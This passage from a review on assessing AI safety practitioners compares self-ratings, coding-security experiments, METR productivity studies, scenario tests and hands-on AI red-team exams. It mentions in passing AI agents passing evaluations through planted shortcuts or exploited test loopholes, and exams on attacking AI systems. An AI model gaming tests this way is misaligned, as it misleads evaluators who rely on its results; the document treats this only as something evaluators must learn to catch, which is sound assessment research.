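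The correction is larger for the teachers, because Zhang and colleagues split their test into short parts. Their highest correlation would rise from .24 to about .32, and their lowest from .07 to about .10. Unreliable measurement therefore lowers the correlations somewhat, but even the corrected ones are far too low for self-ratings to replace a test.

### Judging a test just taken

Self-ratings are more accurate when people judge something specific they have just done. Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, analysed data from 10,455 Canadian adults in an international survey of literacy, numeracy and problem solving. After the assessment, the adults estimated the share of questions they had answered correctly, choosing one of five bands from "20% or less" to "81–100%".

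Most thought they had done well, with 69% choosing one of the top two bands. More skilled people tended to choose higher bands, and an increase of one standard deviation in measured skill multiplied the odds of choosing a higher band by about four. Under the assumptions of the researchers' model, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly .6 between skill and underlying confidence, about ten times Verí's estimate for AI literacy.

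The comparison isn't exact. The Canadian sample ranged from people who struggled to read to people with doctorates, and people who differ that much are easier to tell apart. The Canadians had also just seen the questions they were judging, while someone completing MAILS has to decide what "understanding AI" includes and whom to compare themselves with. For practitioners, this suggests that "How many of the planted flaws do you think you found?" is a better question than "How good are you at evaluation?"

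At equal skill, women's odds of placing themselves in a higher band were a bit less than half of men's. People who said they had tried hard also rated themselves higher than their skill justified, probably because they took effort as a sign of success. An employer who shortlists by self-rating could therefore favour men over equally skilled women, and people who report more effort over people with more skill.

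### Are the least skilled the most overconfident?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that mismatches between self-ratings and scores may reflect the Dunning-Kruger effect, the claim that people who are bad at something are especially bad at noticing it. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic. Students in the bottom quarter averaged around the 12th percentile but thought they were at about the 62nd. Top students slightly underestimated their standing. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to do a task well and to recognise when they have done it badly, so someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar can't see their own grammatical errors.

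If the least skilled practitioners overrate their competence, that is a serious problem for AI safety. An evaluator who doesn't know that models can exploit loopholes in a test would confidently accept a score inflated that way, so the evaluators who most need their work checked would be the least likely to ask for it.

The idea is plausible, but the famous pattern is weak evidence for it, because regression to the mean produces much the same pattern. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Suppose everybody estimates their own percentile in the same way. They all start from 60, because people tend to think they are a bit better than average, and move three-tenths of the way that their real skill would justify, give or take some random error. No group has less insight than any other. The averages would still look like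 this:

| Quarter of people by test score | Average actual percentile | Average self-estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 49 | 36 points too high |
| Second | 37.5 | 56 | 19 points too high |
| Third | 62.5 | 64 | 1 point too high |
| Highest | 87.5 | 71 | 16 points too low |

In the example, the least skilled people have by far the largest gap between self-rating and test score, although everyone is equally good at judging their own skill. This is partly because people with the lowest scores have almost no room to underestimate themselves.

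Luck on the test adds to the effect. Some of the lowest scorers had a bad day, so their true skill is higher than their score. On a test with a reliability of .83, the true scores of people who score 2 standard deviations below average are about 1.66 below, on average. If they estimated their true skill perfectly, they would still look overconfident by an average of a third of a standard deviation.

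For this reason, Das and colleagues compared each person's self-estimate with what the model predicted for someone of the same skill, instead of subtracting skill from the estimate. They counted the tenth of people who most exceeded the prediction as overconfident. The overconfident share was close to 10% in every fifth of the population, from the least to the most skilled. But this doesn't refute Kruger and Dunning, because comparing people only with others of equal skill produces roughly equal shares almost automatically.

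A fairer test is whether low performers' estimates are more scattered, or less sensitive to differences in skill, than high performers'. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski looked for these patterns in 929 people's ratings of their own intelligence and found almost no sign of either. A year later, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths compared statistical models of how people estimate their scores on grammar and logic tests. They concluded that low performers were somewhat worse at telling whether their answers were right.

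The effect may be real in some areas but is probably much smaller than the well-known graphs suggest. Whatever the cause, some low performers are confident, and an employer can't identify them by asking how confident they are. The cause matters more for training. If poor performers can't recognise good work, showing them examples of it should improve their self-ratings as well as their skill. If the pattern is mostly statistical, the same lesson would be just as useful for everyone else.

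In 2006 Dave Davis and colleagues reviewed studies that compared doctors' self-assessments with outside assessments. In 13 of 20 comparisons, they found little relationship, none, or an inverse one. Several of the studies found that the least skilled doctors assessed themselves least accurately, which regression to the mean could partly explain. The weak relationship overall is harder to explain away. Since these doctors were qualified professionals judging their own field, certified AI safety practitioners could plausibly have the same problem.

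### When self-reports do predict performance

The low correlations come mainly from questions about general ability. People may be better at reporting what they usually do. Gabriel Lau and colleagues developed the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, a self-report questionnaire like MAILS. Its 13 questions cover checking AI output, wanting to understand how AI arrives at its answers, and reflecting on responsible use. But Verí reports that, across six studies with 1,341 people, higher scorers used more kinds of checks, did so more often, and more accurately judged whether claims were true in a fact-checking task with a chatbot.

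This is the best evidence in this literature that self-reports can be useful, because the researchers compared people's answers with what they did, not just with another questionnaire. It also fits Zell and Krizan's review, in which specific self-evaluations were more accurate than broad ones. People can answer "How often do you open the sources that a chatbot cites?" just by remembering their own behaviour, but to answer "How good are you at spotting false claims?" they have to know about the false claims they missed.

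Verí's review doesn't give the strength of the relationship, so it can't be compared with .055. Asking about habits also doesn't always work. It didn't with the French pupils' questionnaire on monitoring their own thinking, perhaps because that covered thinking in general and not checking an AI's output. People can also fake answers about habits at least as easily as answers about skill, since any job applicant can guess that an employer wants to hear "always".

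Yueqiao Jin and colleagues gave 83 people GLAT, a 20-question test of generative AI knowledge, and a questionnaire on which they rated their general skill with ChatGPT. The participants then completed tasks with the help of generative AI. Test scores predicted how well people did on the tasks, but self-ratings did not improve the prediction once the researchers had accounted for test scores and starting performance.

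These results could help employers write better questions for practitioners. Candidates asked to "rate your ability to evaluate AI agents from 1 to 10" are likely to guess. An employer could instead ask about behaviour, such as "In your last three evaluations, how many transcripts did you read in full, and what did you find?", and check the answer against the records. The answer is still a self-report, but a candidate who inflated it would risk being caught.

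### Would safety staff judge themselves any better?

None of these samples consists of AI safety practitioners. They are mostly German-speaking members of an online panel, Taiwanese teachers and Canadian adults. The closest group is the 105 people in Markus and colleagues' study with a background in informatics or data science. They scored a little under half a standard deviation higher on the AI test than the other participants, but the published correlation of .04 is for all 514 people. Verí came across a comparison in a professional population but hadn't extracted its results.

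Practitioners might judge their own skill more accurately than members of the public judge theirs. They know what the tasks involve, and many have seen colleagues do them better or worse. A red-teamer also gets clear feedback, because an attack either breaks a safeguard or doesn't.

Other features of the work would make accurate self-rating harder. An evaluator who overlooks a leaked answer may never find out, so nothing corrects their confidence. Experts also disagree about what counts as a correct judgement, as shown by the low agreement between two researchers labelling the same agent runs. And practitioners are more alike in skill than the general public, which weakens the correlation between self-ratings and skill. A correlation of .29 in a broad population would fall to about .15 in a group with half the spread of skill, even if its members had just as much insight into their own ability.

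A single employer has too few staff to settle how closely self-ratings match test scores. With 30 evaluators and an observed correlation of .30, the 95% confidence interval would run from about -.07 to .60. If ISC2, a certification body, added two questions asking 3,000 pilot candidates to rate their readiness before the exam and estimate their score after it, it could measure each answer's correlation with the actual score to within about .04. ISC2 could publish the correlations without revealing the exam's content, but they would show only how well security staff judge their knowledge.

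To learn whether practitioners can judge their own work, researchers have to watch them do it. A Navy training programme has tried realistic AI tasks alongside general tests. In several experiments, researchers have asked software developers to judge their own speed or code quality.

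## Experiments in which developers judged their own work

Like AI security staff and evaluators, software developers write code, look for faults in it and decide when it is good enough to use. Several research teams have given developers a task, asked them how well it went, and then checked whether they were right. Most of these teams were mainly studying how AI coding assistants affect people's work, so their evidence on self-judgement is partly a by-product.

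### Confidence in the security of code

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned people to work with or without an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. After exclusions, 47 people remained, most of them university students; 33 had the assistant and 14 didn't. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. Participants rated how secure they thought their answers were, and two raters judged the code. The table gives the share of answers the raters classed as secure.

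| Task | With the assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify the sender | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the C language | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse than people without it on four of the five tasks, but on average they rated their answers as more secure on all five. One participant received encryption code that left out the authentication tag, which lets a recipient detect tampering, and assumed that no tag was needed because the code didn't return one. The participant would have had to know about tags already to notice the omission.

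The sample was small, and each person in the control group accounts for 7 percentage points. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for people's backgrounds, the assistant's effect on security narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .056). Some of the figures on belief are even less certain. Among people who wrote insecure encryption code, those who had the assistant rated their belief that the code was secure at 3.5 on average, against 2.0 for those without the assistant, but the 2.0 is an average of only two people.

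Codex is also several generations old, so the study is now mostly of historical interest. Two experiments from 2026 used newer assistants.

For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues hired 44 professional developers through an online marketplace. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, an assistant then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. The researchers randomly varied which task came with Copilot and which came first. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox. The developers knew the researchers would judge the security of their code.

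On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But none of the solutions the researchers checked was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, nobody's connection code checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could have impersonated the server.

After each task, the developers rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed in 8 of 44 ratings without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it. This difference is in the same direction as in Perry's experiment, but it could easily be due to chance, and Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on the ratings. Developers mostly failed to recognise insecure code, with or without AI help.

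Since every solution had faults, the results can't show whether the more confident developers wrote better code. The standard was also strict, and some developers may have meant that their code was secure enough for a two-hour exercise. The marking was reliable, with a kappa of 0.97 between the two reviewers, compared with 0.25 for the two researchers who labelled AI agents' runs as legitimate or unearned passes. The reviewers had a published list of mistakes to look for, which AI evaluators often lack.

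Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers, including freelancers, build a small website where people could register, log in and keep a list of links. They assigned 53 developers to work without AI, 53 to use the free version of Google's Gemini and 53 to use the paid version. They scored the code from 0 to 5 on protection against common attacks and safe password storage. Among the 138 people whose code worked, average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. No difference between any two groups was statistically significant.

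These researchers also gave participants a standard questionnaire about their confidence in their ability to develop secure software. Confidence didn't predict the security score. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence multiplied the odds of passing each check by 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.09). Programming experience was a better predictor, though still a weak one. An increase of one standard deviation in experience, about five years, multiplied the odds by 1.23, which would raise a developer's chance of passing each check from 40% to about 45%.

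Jost and colleagues excluded 30 of the 189 people who finished, for using AI when told not to or for not using the assigned version. These exclusions could have made the groups differ in ways other than the tool. Only four participants held a certificate in IT security, too few to compare certified developers with the rest.

Developers can also worry about security in general without acting on it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes coding sessions with 14 developers, most of whom said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive work. None of them mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed security problems that the task hadn't pointed out.

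Neither Mousavi's team nor Jost's reproduced Perry's finding that an assistant makes code less secure. But neither team tested the latest AI agents, which can write and check code with little help. If an agent writes secure code by default, developers who believe their code is secure will be right more often without having learned anything about security. An employer would then learn little about whether developers can check the agent's work from seeing that their confidence was usually justified.

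### Beliefs about working faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied how well developers judge the time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools.

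For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected on average to need 76 minutes with it. After the study, they estimated it had taken 80. The measured time was 119 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 102 to 139. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting about 61 or 62 minutes.

The same developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at .64 for tasks done with AI and .59 for those done without it, compared with a pooled correlation of about .05 between self-ratings and test scores in AI literacy. This is probably because developers find out how long each task takes and can learn from it. They almost never do the same task both with and without AI, so they don't see how much time AI saved or added.

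Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake less effort for less time.

The trial measured how fast developers worked. It didn't test their safety skills or whether they could tell good code from bad, and strict reviewers checked most of the work before it entered the projects. A developer who misjudges how much time AI saves could still be excellent at finding faults.

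Developers sometimes underestimate AI's benefit, too. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues had programmers write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), estimated the gain at only about 35%. Developers in the two experiments gave fairly similar estimates, 20% and 35%, although AI slowed one group down and greatly sped up the other. They may have been reporting a general impression of AI more than what happened in the experiments.

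#### What changed in 2026

METR began a second experiment with newer AI tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

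The researchers think these figures probably understate the gain, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If a developer has one task like that and two others that take two hours either way, the full set takes 24 hours without AI and six with it. If the developer holds back the long task, the experiment would show no gain.

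METR is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments and fixed tasks. The early-2025 slowdown probably no longer describes how AI affects developers' speed. But it is still useful evidence about self-judgement, because the follow-up compares only measured times and doesn't show whether developers' estimates have become more accurate.

People still report large gains from AI in surveys. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median reported gains in the value of their work were smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR also noted that only its 2025 trial had compared people's estimates with measured results for the same people and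 the same outcome, so this comparison has been made for only 16 developers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considers polls in which Anthropic employees rated their own productivity. Employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while benchmark scores for the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

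The employees may still have been right, because the figures 12 and 1.9 measure different things. If half of a project goes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't speed up, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already given little weight to a survey on staff use of AI, citing the sample size, the wording and METR's own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

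### Estimating a score after working with AI

When a developer "agrees" that their code is secure, researchers can't measure exactly how accurate that rating is, because it doesn't correspond to a score. They can more easily check a person's guess at how many answers they got right. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), people used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and then estimated their own scores.

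*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises the results of two studies, with 246 and 452 people, as a gain of about 3 points from AI help and an overestimate of about 4 points. Someone who got 13 problems right would typically have guessed 17. Strong and weak scorers overestimated themselves by about the same amount, whereas the weakest usually do so the most. Comparing people's guesses with their scores is enough to show that the guesses were too high, but measuring how much of the error AI caused would require a comparison with similar people working without AI.

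An average overestimate doesn't show whether an employer could use people's guesses to choose between them. Suppose three people score 10, 12 and 14. If they guess 14, 16 and 18, each overestimates by 4 points, but the person with the highest guess is still the best scorer. If they all guess 16, the average overestimate is also 4 points, but the guesses can't help the employer choose. An equal overestimate at every skill level is closer to the first case, although individual guesses could still vary a lot around the average. Fernandes and colleagues are more pessimistic, and describe their results as a loss of people's ability to monitor their own performance.

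The researchers used logic puzzles and didn't test safety practitioners. But practitioners also use AI to check work, for instance when evaluators have a model read an agent's transcripts. An evaluator who reads a fluent summary of 50 transcripts could easily feel that they had checked all 50. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* also warns that people who stop after one prompt get less out of ChatGPT than they realise. Asking the model to defend or recheck its answer would give them more chances to notice a mistake.

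### Strengths and limits of the experiments

A questionnaire paired with a test can show that confident people don't know much more than others, while an experiment can show what they do, such as submit insecure code. An experiment also gives everyone a known task and a checkable result, so a low correlation between confidence and skill can't be explained by people having different ideas of what "good at AI" means.

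Other studies of AI and productivity often mix people's impressions with objective measurements. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, found that measures of time were evenly split between the two. Even closely related results could usually be compared only by whether they showed improvement or decline, not by how much. If people misjudge the time they save, a review that combines both kinds of result could make AI look better or worse than it is.

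The coding experiments differ greatly from safety work, since no participant had to decide whether an AI system was safe enough to use. Most tasks took a few hours at most, and each experiment had between 14 and 159 participants. Developers in the security studies received a fixed payment, so they had little financial reason to keep looking for flaws. A safety evaluator who signs a report before a model's release has more reason to be careful, but may also feel pressure to finish quickly.

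Most of the teams also compared group averages, but an employer needs to know whether the more confident of two candidates is likely to do better work. Of the code security studies, only Jost's tested this directly, and it found that greater confidence did not predict better work.

### Whether feedback on the job would help

A defender of self-assessment could reply that these experiments remove most of the feedback that corrects developers at work, such as code review, failed tests and user complaints. After a few years of that feedback, professionals might have a good idea of what they can and can't do.

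The trial of experienced developers partly supports this. The developers could predict how long tasks would take, which they had learned from years of finishing tasks, but not how AI affected their speed, which they had rarely had a chance to check. Experience with AI wasn't enough to correct their estimate of the time it saved, which only fell from 24% to 20% over the study, although some had used the tools for dozens of hours. This suggests that feedback helps when it is about the specific thing a person is judging.

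Security work often lacks that kind of feedback. Insecure code can run for years before anyone attacks it, and by then its author may have moved to another job. The developers in Mousavi's study could have asked Copilot to look for problems, but only two deliberately raised security with it. When the researchers later asked for a review, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption settings, but fewer than half of the missing checks on the server's name. It also didn't mention several faults in the Gmail task, so a developer who relied on its review would still have been overconfident.

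Knowing about research on overconfidence might also make self-ratings more accurate. In METR's survey, its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They are the closest to AI safety practitioners of anyone in these studies, since METR evaluates AI systems. METR thinks the most likely explanation for the small reported gains is that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and so answered more accurately. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may have helped them less because their work is different. Nobody measured their actual gains, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

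An employer could test the reply. Before each review of their work, evaluators would estimate how many errors the reviewer would find. Half of them, chosen at random, would see the reviewer's count soon afterwards, and the rest only at the end of the year. If the first group's estimates became more accurate than the second's, feedback would be improving their self-judgement. The reviewers would have to be good at finding errors, though, or the evaluators would learn to predict only the errors that reviewers notice.

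## Scenario tasks, work samples and simulators

Employers and certification bodies can examine AI safety practitioners the way the researchers examined developers, by setting a task and checking the result. The task can be a work sample, which is a piece of the job itself, such as reviewing an old evaluation report. It can also be a scenario that describes or imitates a situation from the job, or a simulator that responds to what the candidate does. All of these take more expert time than a multiple-choice exam, so examiners need to know whether the scores are a better guide to how people work.

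### Designing and scoring a scenario

An examiner starts by choosing a situation where good practitioners act differently from poor ones. Verí suggests collecting critical incidents, real cases where somebody's decision made things much better or worse. Experts then rate the possible responses for safety, effectiveness and quality of evidence, and a few volunteers think aloud while they try the task. If the volunteers get stuck on an obscure term and never reach the decision, the examiner should rewrite the scenario.

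The scenario also needs enough context to have a right answer. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, gives the example of a robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. An engineer should rate this fault as minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning.

Next, the examiner lists behaviours that a marker can see, such as opening the transcript of every pass before reporting a score.

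A rubric turns these behaviours into marks, and a careless one can reward the wrong people. Take the earlier example of 20 transcripts with six planted shortcuts. One candidate approves everything without reading it and scores 70%, enough to pass many exams, because the other 14 transcripts are honest passes. Another finds all six shortcuts but wrongly rejects five honest passes, and scores 75%. A third finds only three shortcuts but rejects no honest passes, and scores highest, at 85%. The examiner would do better to set two limits, such as at least five shortcuts found and at most two honest passes rejected, which would fail all three candidates.

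Markers need training as well. They can grade the same recorded performances, then compare and discuss their grades before they mark real candidates. They also have to learn which differences between candidates to ignore. According to Siddique, five experienced engineers who analyse the same system will draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures could combine to cause an accident). A marker who expects one particular diagram would fail competent people.

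Some mistakes are so serious that good work elsewhere shouldn't make up for them. Verí's example is giving an AI agent permission to change files during a task that only requires reading them. An examiner can automatically fail anyone who makes such a mistake, but careful people also make them occasionally. Suppose a careful practitioner makes a disqualifying mistake in 3% of scenarios and a careless practitioner does so in 20%, and that mistakes in different scenarios are independent.

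| Rule | Careful candidates who fail | Careless candidates who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 scenarios, no mistakes allowed | 9% | 49% |
| 10 scenarios, no mistakes allowed | 26% | 89% |
| 10 scenarios, one mistake allowed | 3% | 62% |

A strict rule in a long exam catches most careless people but also fails a quarter of the careful ones. The best rule depends on how much harm a careless practitioner could do in the job.

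### Scenario questions in a Navy training programme

*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) compared a general AI test with scenario questions in a US Navy programme. The trainees were learning to operate and maintain robots and took six modules on using AI systems. Most had no education beyond high school.

The researchers first used a test of AI literacy written for university students, but it was out of date. One question assumed that people could identify an AI by making ironic remarks, which models now understand well. The researchers dropped 17 questions and wrote 13 new ones for the second group of 13 trainees, who took the course in early 2025.

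After the course, the second group competed in four tasks involving AI. One was a set of multiple-choice questions about naval situations. In one question, a trainee is checking a model that predicts landing gear failures, and many of the engineers' reports contain only vague entries such as "general maintenance". The trainee has to recognise that inconsistent labels may make it hard to train the model. This is a written test about decisions, so it is less realistic than the other three.

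Trainees had to collect and organise photographs for a system that helps ground robots detect intruders, then explain in writing how they did it. They also drove a robot on three-minute runs, photographed objects such as footballs, labelled the pictures and used them to train a detection model. The researchers scored the model by how well it balanced missed objects against false alarms.

The table shows how the two tests correlated with these three tasks, for the ten people with complete results.

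| Task | Scenario questions | General AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their work in writing | .70 | .24 |
| Training a detection model | .61 | .43 |
| Collecting and organising photographs | .39 | .51 |

The scenario questions predicted performance better than the general test on two of the three tasks. One sentence in the paper describes the general test as more predictive for the written explanations, but this is probably an error, because the correlations and another passage show the general test ahead only on the photographs.

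With only ten people, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about .13 to .92 for the correlation of .70, and about -.46 to .76 for the correlation of .24. Based on a standard test for comparing two correlations from the same people, the gap on written explanations seems unlikely to be due to chance (p is about .02), though this evidence is weaker because three gaps were tested. The other two gaps could easily be due to chance.

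The scenario questions also had some advantages, because the same team wrote them around the same themes as the course, and trainees answered them during the competition, so anyone tired or unmotivated that day would have done worse on everything. Unlike the general test, they had a naval setting and required people to analyse a problem instead of recalling facts. Bogart and colleagues don't know which difference mattered. If it was the setting, examiners would have to write separate questions for every industry, which would be expensive.

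Trainees' scores on the general test didn't rise significantly after the course, but their scores on the course's own quizzes did. The team treats this as evidence that general tests miss practical learning. But the quizzes before and after each module were identical, so trainees may have improved partly because they had already seen the questions. Nobody took the scenario questions before the course, so it is unclear whether they would have detected any learning.

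The study is a good reason to try scenario questions with AI safety practitioners, but it doesn't establish what correlation to expect. The researchers also compared the tests with competition tasks, not with the trainees' later work in the Navy.

### How air traffic controllers are assessed

Other professions have used realistic assessment for much longer. Trainee air traffic controllers at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises in a simulator. A colleague plays the pilots, and the trainee directs aircraft through a fictional airspace called Medway. The final assessment uses exercises that trainees haven't seen. Written and oral exams cover subjects such as aviation law.

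Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted this assessment to test two AI agents. The procedure comes from the college's assessment of human trainees:

1. The candidate controls traffic in three runs of 30 minutes each.
2. An instructor watches each run and writes a report with evidence for every grade. Each competency gets one of four grades: fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.
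3. A certified assessor reads the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory.
4. The candidate passes only if every competency is satisfactory.

Human trainees are assessed on safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication and human factors, which includes how they respond to their mistakes. The researchers did not assess the agents on communication or human factors.

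The assessor examines every grade below "fully achieved" and looks for patterns instead of adding up marks, so a small isolated error rarely causes a failure, while the same flaw in all three runs probably will. Safety errors count for much more, and a single one often lowers the grade severely. This takes more judgement than an automatic-failure rule, but it reduces the risk of failing a good candidate over one trivial error.

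Instructors also grade how candidates achieve a result. Aircraft have to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and trainees learn to give instructions that would keep them apart even if no further instructions followed. One of the agents, Hawk, kept the required distances in every run, but the assessor counted six occasions when its instructions hadn't ensured them in advance. A scoring system that only counted dangerous approaches between aircraft would have missed these. In August 2025 Hawk was satisfactory in three competencies but unsatisfactory in safety, so it didn't meet the standard.

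An evaluator could reach the right conclusion about a model without having read the transcripts. A marker who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether the evaluator read them, so the evaluator could pass the exam and then miss a problem in the next model.

The researchers also checked whether instructors agree. At least seven instructors scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was .59. If several instructors score the same run and the college averages their scores, reliability rises according to the Spearman-Brown formula:

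reliability with k raters = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = .59, averaging two instructors' scores would give a reliability of about .74, and averaging three would give about .81. One instructor's grade for one run is therefore fairly weak evidence, which is a good reason to use three runs and a separate assessor.

A simulator also has to be realistic in the details that affect decisions. Instructors judged that an aircraft's position could be off by half the minimum horizontal distance between aircraft, or by 500 feet vertically, without changing which aircraft were likely to conflict. Over 92% of simulated aircraft stayed within both limits, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. The makers of a simulator for AI evaluators could likewise start by asking experienced evaluators which details would change a decision.

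The marking would be harder to copy. NATS teaches one method of controlling traffic, and instructors reward candidates who follow it. The second agent, Falcon, scored lower than Hawk on controlling because it looked for highly efficient routes that didn't fit that method. Rewarding the standard method is reasonable in aviation, where other people depend on a controller being predictable. AI safety practitioners don't have an agreed method, so markers who insisted on one could fail people for using a better one.

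### Simulator scores and patient care

The best evidence that simulator scores are related to performance in real work comes from medicine. Brydges, Hatala and colleagues (2015), in *Linking simulation-based educational assessments and patient-related outcomes*, combined 33 studies with 1,203 participants, mostly doctors in specialist training. Each study compared simulation scores with a measure from real patient care.

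| Measure from real care | Pooled correlation | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clinician did | .51 | .38 to .62 | 27 |
| How long it took | .44 | .15 to .66 | 7 |
| What happened to the patient | .24 | -.02 to .47 | 5 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a clinician in the top half on the simulator has about a 67% chance of being in the top half for what they do with real patients, and about a 58% chance for patients' outcomes. The correlation with outcomes is probably weaker because they also depend on how ill the patient was and on the rest of the team. That correlation is also less certain, since only five studies measured it.

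Brydges and colleagues concluded that well-tested simulations could replace workplace assessment for some procedural skills, such as inserting a tube or examining an organ with a camera. Clinicians repeat these procedures many times and can see the results. Judging whether an AI model is hiding an ability is a much less uniform task, so a simulator for AI evaluators might predict performance less well.

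A simulator could measure skill accurately without improving it, so studies of training are a separate matter. Evidence that simulation training prevents deaths or serious harm is limited, according to the review *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education*. Most of it comes from small studies at single hospitals.

An AI safety employer could make a similar comparison by scoring evaluators on how well they find planted shortcuts, then having a second team recheck a random sample of their real reports over the following year. The correlation between those scores and the errors in the reports would be analogous to the medical figure for what clinicians did. Harm caused by the models would be a poor outcome measure, because serious incidents are rare and have many causes.

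### Hands-on AI security exams

Candidates can already take practical exams in AI security. The certification body GIAC has hands-on questions, called CyberLive, in which candidates work on virtual machines (computers that run in software) with the tools that security staff use. According to GIAC's *CyberLive proves you've got what it takes*, these questions usually count for more than multiple-choice ones, and candidates who get most of them wrong shouldn't expect to pass.

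In a 2026 demonstration, GIAC showed three sample tasks, which required candidates to find the last five characters of a malware file's digital fingerprint, identify a computer that was accepting connections on a particular port, and work out which file in a folder had hidden data attached. GIAC scores only the answer, so two different ways of getting the fingerprint earned full marks. This makes marking consistent and doesn't penalise unusual methods, but a candidate who reached the answer recklessly would score as well as one who worked carefully.

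The tasks also have to be short. GIAC's Offensive AI Analyst exam, which covers the use of AI in attacks, has 56 questions in two hours, or just over two minutes each on average. GIAC used a standard-setting study to set the pass mark at 67%. Its AI Penetration Tester certification, which covers attacks on AI systems, is closer to a red-teamer's job and goes on general sale in February 2027. GIAC promises hands-on testing for this exam too, but in each of the seven published exam objectives it says only that candidates will "understand" a subject or "be familiar with" it.

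OffSec, a security training company, offers a much longer exam. Its AI Red Teamer candidates have 24 hours to break into a simulated company network that uses AI, and another 24 hours to write a report. A proctor supervises every candidate. OffSec opened the first exam dates in July 2026.

The network has eight machines worth points and two with no weaknesses, included for realism. Six of the eight form two separate chains of three, in which the candidate breaks into one machine to reach the next. Each machine in the chains is worth 15 points if it has an AI weakness and 10 if it has a traditional one. A separate AI-focused machine is worth 15, and a final machine that both chains lead to is worth 5. Candidates need 75 of the 100 points to pass.

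These numbers imply that four of the six machines in the chains have AI weaknesses. With the separate machine, AI accounts for 75 points and everything else for 25. A candidate who solves only three of the five AI machines can get at most 70 points. Nobody can pass on traditional hacking skills alone, which makes this a better safeguard than a plain total score.

Each chain is worth at least 35 points, so a candidate who can't get past the first machine in either one will probably fail the 24-hour exam, even if they would have done well on the rest.

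Candidates also have to document every step so that a competent reader could repeat the attack. OffSec may give no points for a machine if the documentation is poor, and it automatically fails candidates whose reports are late. Writing the report resembles the job, since a developer can't fix a flaw from a report that doesn't explain how to reproduce it. The report also gives markers evidence of how the candidate worked, which GIAC's short answers don't.

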